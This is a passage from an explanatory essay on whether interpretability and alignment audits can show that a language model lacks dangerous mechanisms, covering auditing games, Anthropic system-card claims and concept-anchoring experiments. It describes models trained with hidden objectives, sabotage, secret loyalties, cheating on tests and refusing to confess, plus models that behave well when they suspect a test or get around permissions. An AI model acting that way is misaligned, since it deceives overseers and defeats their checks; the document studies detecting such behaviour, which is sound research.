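Mathematical proof could in principle establish absence, but *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the research organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC has supported work that uses an understanding of a network's internals to prove bounds on its performance. It is instead looking for mathematical explanations that fall short of proof but could still help verify that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations.

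### Nanda's argument and the case for partial evidence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that looking inside models might allow developers to block all jailbreaks systematically and to characterise what dangerous knowledge a model has. Many people in AI safety went further and argued that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect a deceptive model. They reasoned that a capable deceptive model could say whatever its developers wanted to hear, but that faking its internal processing would be much harder.

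Nanda once believed this himself. In his essay, he argues that critics hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to measure progress against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules and special cases alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that deception belongs to the cleaner part, but he isn't sure. A very capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that a particular tool can't read it.

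His central objection is that a researcher who finds no deception circuit may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that failing to find any is little evidence that a model is aligned. He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that behavioural tests can achieve this for superintelligent systems either.

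To get around the problem, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new system from the understood parts and leave out the rest, including any hidden mechanism. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain. Nanda added that an SAE's reconstruction could carry information nobody understood, for example in the exact strengths of its features. At present, the new system would also be much less capable than the original, judging by how much worse GPT-4 predicted text when it ran on a 16-million-feature reconstruction.

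A partial map can still be useful. Nanda recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, with probes that take little compute as an early layer and slower methods for suspicious cases. Another method helps even if it is no more accurate than the others, as long as it makes different mistakes.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some harmful mechanism, and examines it with a map that would reveal such a mechanism 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to

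$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 4.3\%$$

If a behavioural test catches half of such mechanisms, independently of the map, a clean result would lower the chance from 4.3% to 2.2%. But the chance stays at 4.3% if the test catches only mechanisms the map would also have revealed. Even if all the checks were independent, the team would need six as good as the map to get from 10% to below 0.1%. So I think Nanda is right that partial evidence is worth having but falls far short of the reliability some people hoped for.

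Another of Nanda's readers argued that enumerative safety isn't necessary. They reasoned that a nearly aligned model will either help its developers make its successors more aligned or pretend to, and that each tendency reinforces itself over several generations. Developers would then only need to know whether the level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. Detecting a known concept like this is far easier than showing that something is absent, but the detector has to work on each new model, including models that are good at deception. Another reader cited linear probes that detect strategic deception with 95 to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could exceed 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

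### Auditing games

The best evidence on unnamed dangers comes from auditing games, in which one group of researchers gives a model a hidden problem and another tries to find it. Since the organisers know what the problem is, they can measure how often the auditors miss it.

One such game used the 52 invented reward-model biases that also appeared in the NLA tests. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran it in 2025, and three of four human teams discovered the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that auditors can find an objective they haven't been told about, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer.

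AI agents can start each attempt afresh. In July 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, but running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and data search were key to winning. In one investigation, the agent used the tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking for advice about a trip to Switzerland. The researchers developed and tested the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

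Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much broader test. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or inventing citations. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

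| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many openings written by a second model, for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| The same approach, with the target writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The same approach, with the start of the target's answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. The SAE helped little on any type of model, though it did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On the easiest version to audit of the model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, because it could base its questions on SAE features about governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two tools that don't use activations.

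In another case, the audit failed even though the map contained a relevant feature. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The agent saw an SAE feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was cheating on tests. In earlier cases the relevant feature was missing. For example, an SAE for Claude Haiku 3.5 had no feature for the reward-model bias. Here the agent had a useful clue but couldn't turn it into the right hypothesis, so a wider dictionary might not have helped.

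These results may understate what feature maps can do. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger agent might have made better use of the same features. The SAE tool showed only features active on 50 generic prompts at one layer, so it could easily have missed a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. But the games may also have been too easy, because narrow fine-tuning leaves a small, readable change in a model, while a problem that develops over all of training may be more diffuse.

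These results are still useful for judging claims that a problem is absent. On the hardest type of model, agents succeeded in 22% of runs on average. If a real audit did no better, finding nothing would lower the estimated probability of a problem only from 10% to about 8%.

Auditors may not need activations to find many hidden details. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning, and collects the tokens whose scores rise most. On an open copy of the reward-model game, this turned up tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, such as "chocolate" for the bias about recipes and "Kotlin" for one about that programming language. The biases found depended heavily on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text revealed a bias about colour words in Spanish answers, and mathematics problems revealed one about writing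 probabilities as odds. An auditor who used only English prose might have missed both, and a feature map read on the same text could have the same gap.

The most encouraging result comes from an easier test, in which the models were not trained to evade an audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and with two harmless ones. A human auditor read the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

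The agent's own summaries pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but that evidence was lost when it averaged over thousands of them, many of which were erratic in other ways. A team that ranked features by average activity could miss a rare warning sign in the same way. The auditor also knew that some of the models might be saboteurs, which made the task much easier than looking for a problem nobody has described.

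### What developers claim from features

Anthropic already uses partial maps when it assesses new models. In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic reported trying SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles as practical tools for investigating behaviour. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, it used an SAE on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, according to the summary in *White-Box Interpretability*. Its features included ones for strategic manipulation, getting around security, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. Researchers used attribution to find which ones affected a particular action.

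Mapping one layer is enough to show that a concept was active during an incident, but it gives much weaker support for a claim about motives. Karvonen and colleagues quote claims from recent system cards that a model saw its way around a permission as legitimate, or knew that it was hiding misbehaviour. The first claim is reassuring only if it implies that the model would have stopped had it thought the workaround illegitimate, and an active feature can't show that. Most of these case studies also don't compare the tools' findings with what someone could learn from the transcript alone, so it's unclear how much the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, recommend treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive.

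Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. None of these amounts to a claim that anyone has checked every feature.

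Combining several weak arguments is reasonable, but the result depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the odds of such misalignment start at 1 to 9, and each of four arguments halves them. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 144, a probability of 0.7%. If they share a flaw, the four together may be little stronger than one, and the probability would be about 5%. One possible shared flaw is that a model may behave well whenever it suspects a test, which would affect both the current assessment and the lessons from earlier models. The *Risk Report* lists undetected evaluation awareness among its limitations.

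That concern has since grown. Natural language autoencoders had already revealed signs of unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, more often said they suspected a test than any other recent Claude model did, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company relies on external tests, monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts, as well as interpretability.

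Anthropic changed its overall risk assessment because of its models' behaviour. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about what Anthropic's models had done in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

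### Whether concerns can be named beforehand

A targeted map works best if the team can list its concerns in advance. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. If so, a team that labels only the features near a list of known dangers loses much of the benefit of a dictionary. Cammarata's case against targeting supports the same conclusion.

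The auditing results suggest what a list can miss. Of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench*, a safety team would probably have listed secret loyalties and deferring to users who are wrong. It would be less likely to list a model defending the dignity of inanimate objects, or hiding messages about AI welfare in text it believes will become training data.

A list can also distract people from problems they would otherwise have found. One tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested gave the agent transcripts from 106 prepared scenarios, mostly about high-stakes sabotage. With these transcripts, the agent identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But when a model withheld information to protect animals, the agent identified this in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. The agent asked fewer questions of its own, and often used them to test ideas from the transcripts,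 such as self-preservation. Overall, it did slightly worse with the transcripts.

Developers may be able to decide in advance where a model will represent the concerns they can name. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026) describes adding terms to the training loss so that labelled examples of a concept move towards a chosen direction, while the rest of the model organises itself as usual. If this worked in a language model, the developer wouldn't have to search for the concept afterwards or wonder how many of its features the search had missed.

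The experiments used a tiny network that compresses colours into four or five numbers and rebuilds them. About 83 labelled examples, out of roughly 96,000 training samples, were enough to anchor the chosen concept, red. The researchers could then suppress red by subtracting the part of each activation that points along the red direction, as Delisle and Tan did with PC1.

Removing the red component from pure red should leave middle grey, which changes (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) on a scale from 0 to 1, an average squared error of 0.25. The measured error was 0.28. Orange became somewhat less accurate, while colours at right angles to red, such as lime and purple, didn't change.

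Removing red permanently was harder. Setting the weights for its dimension to zero also damaged cyan, because the network had used that dimension for other colours. The solution was to push every example away from the dimension early in training, then let red move into the empty space. Zeroing the weights afterwards removed red and left cyan intact.

The second version is more relevant to absence claims, because the developer knows which weights hold the concept and can delete them. But the researchers haven't tried either version on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer might rebuild a deleted concept from other tokens through attention, or carry it past the intervention in the residual stream. Deception would be much harder to label than red, and deleting the direction for labelled examples of lying might not remove other ways of misleading people.

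The researchers suggest reserving more dimensions than a concept seems to need, so that a developer wouldn't have to know its exact shape in advance. They call this idea speculative. It would still require examples of the concept, so a developer couldn't use it to reserve dimensions for a danger nobody has thought of.
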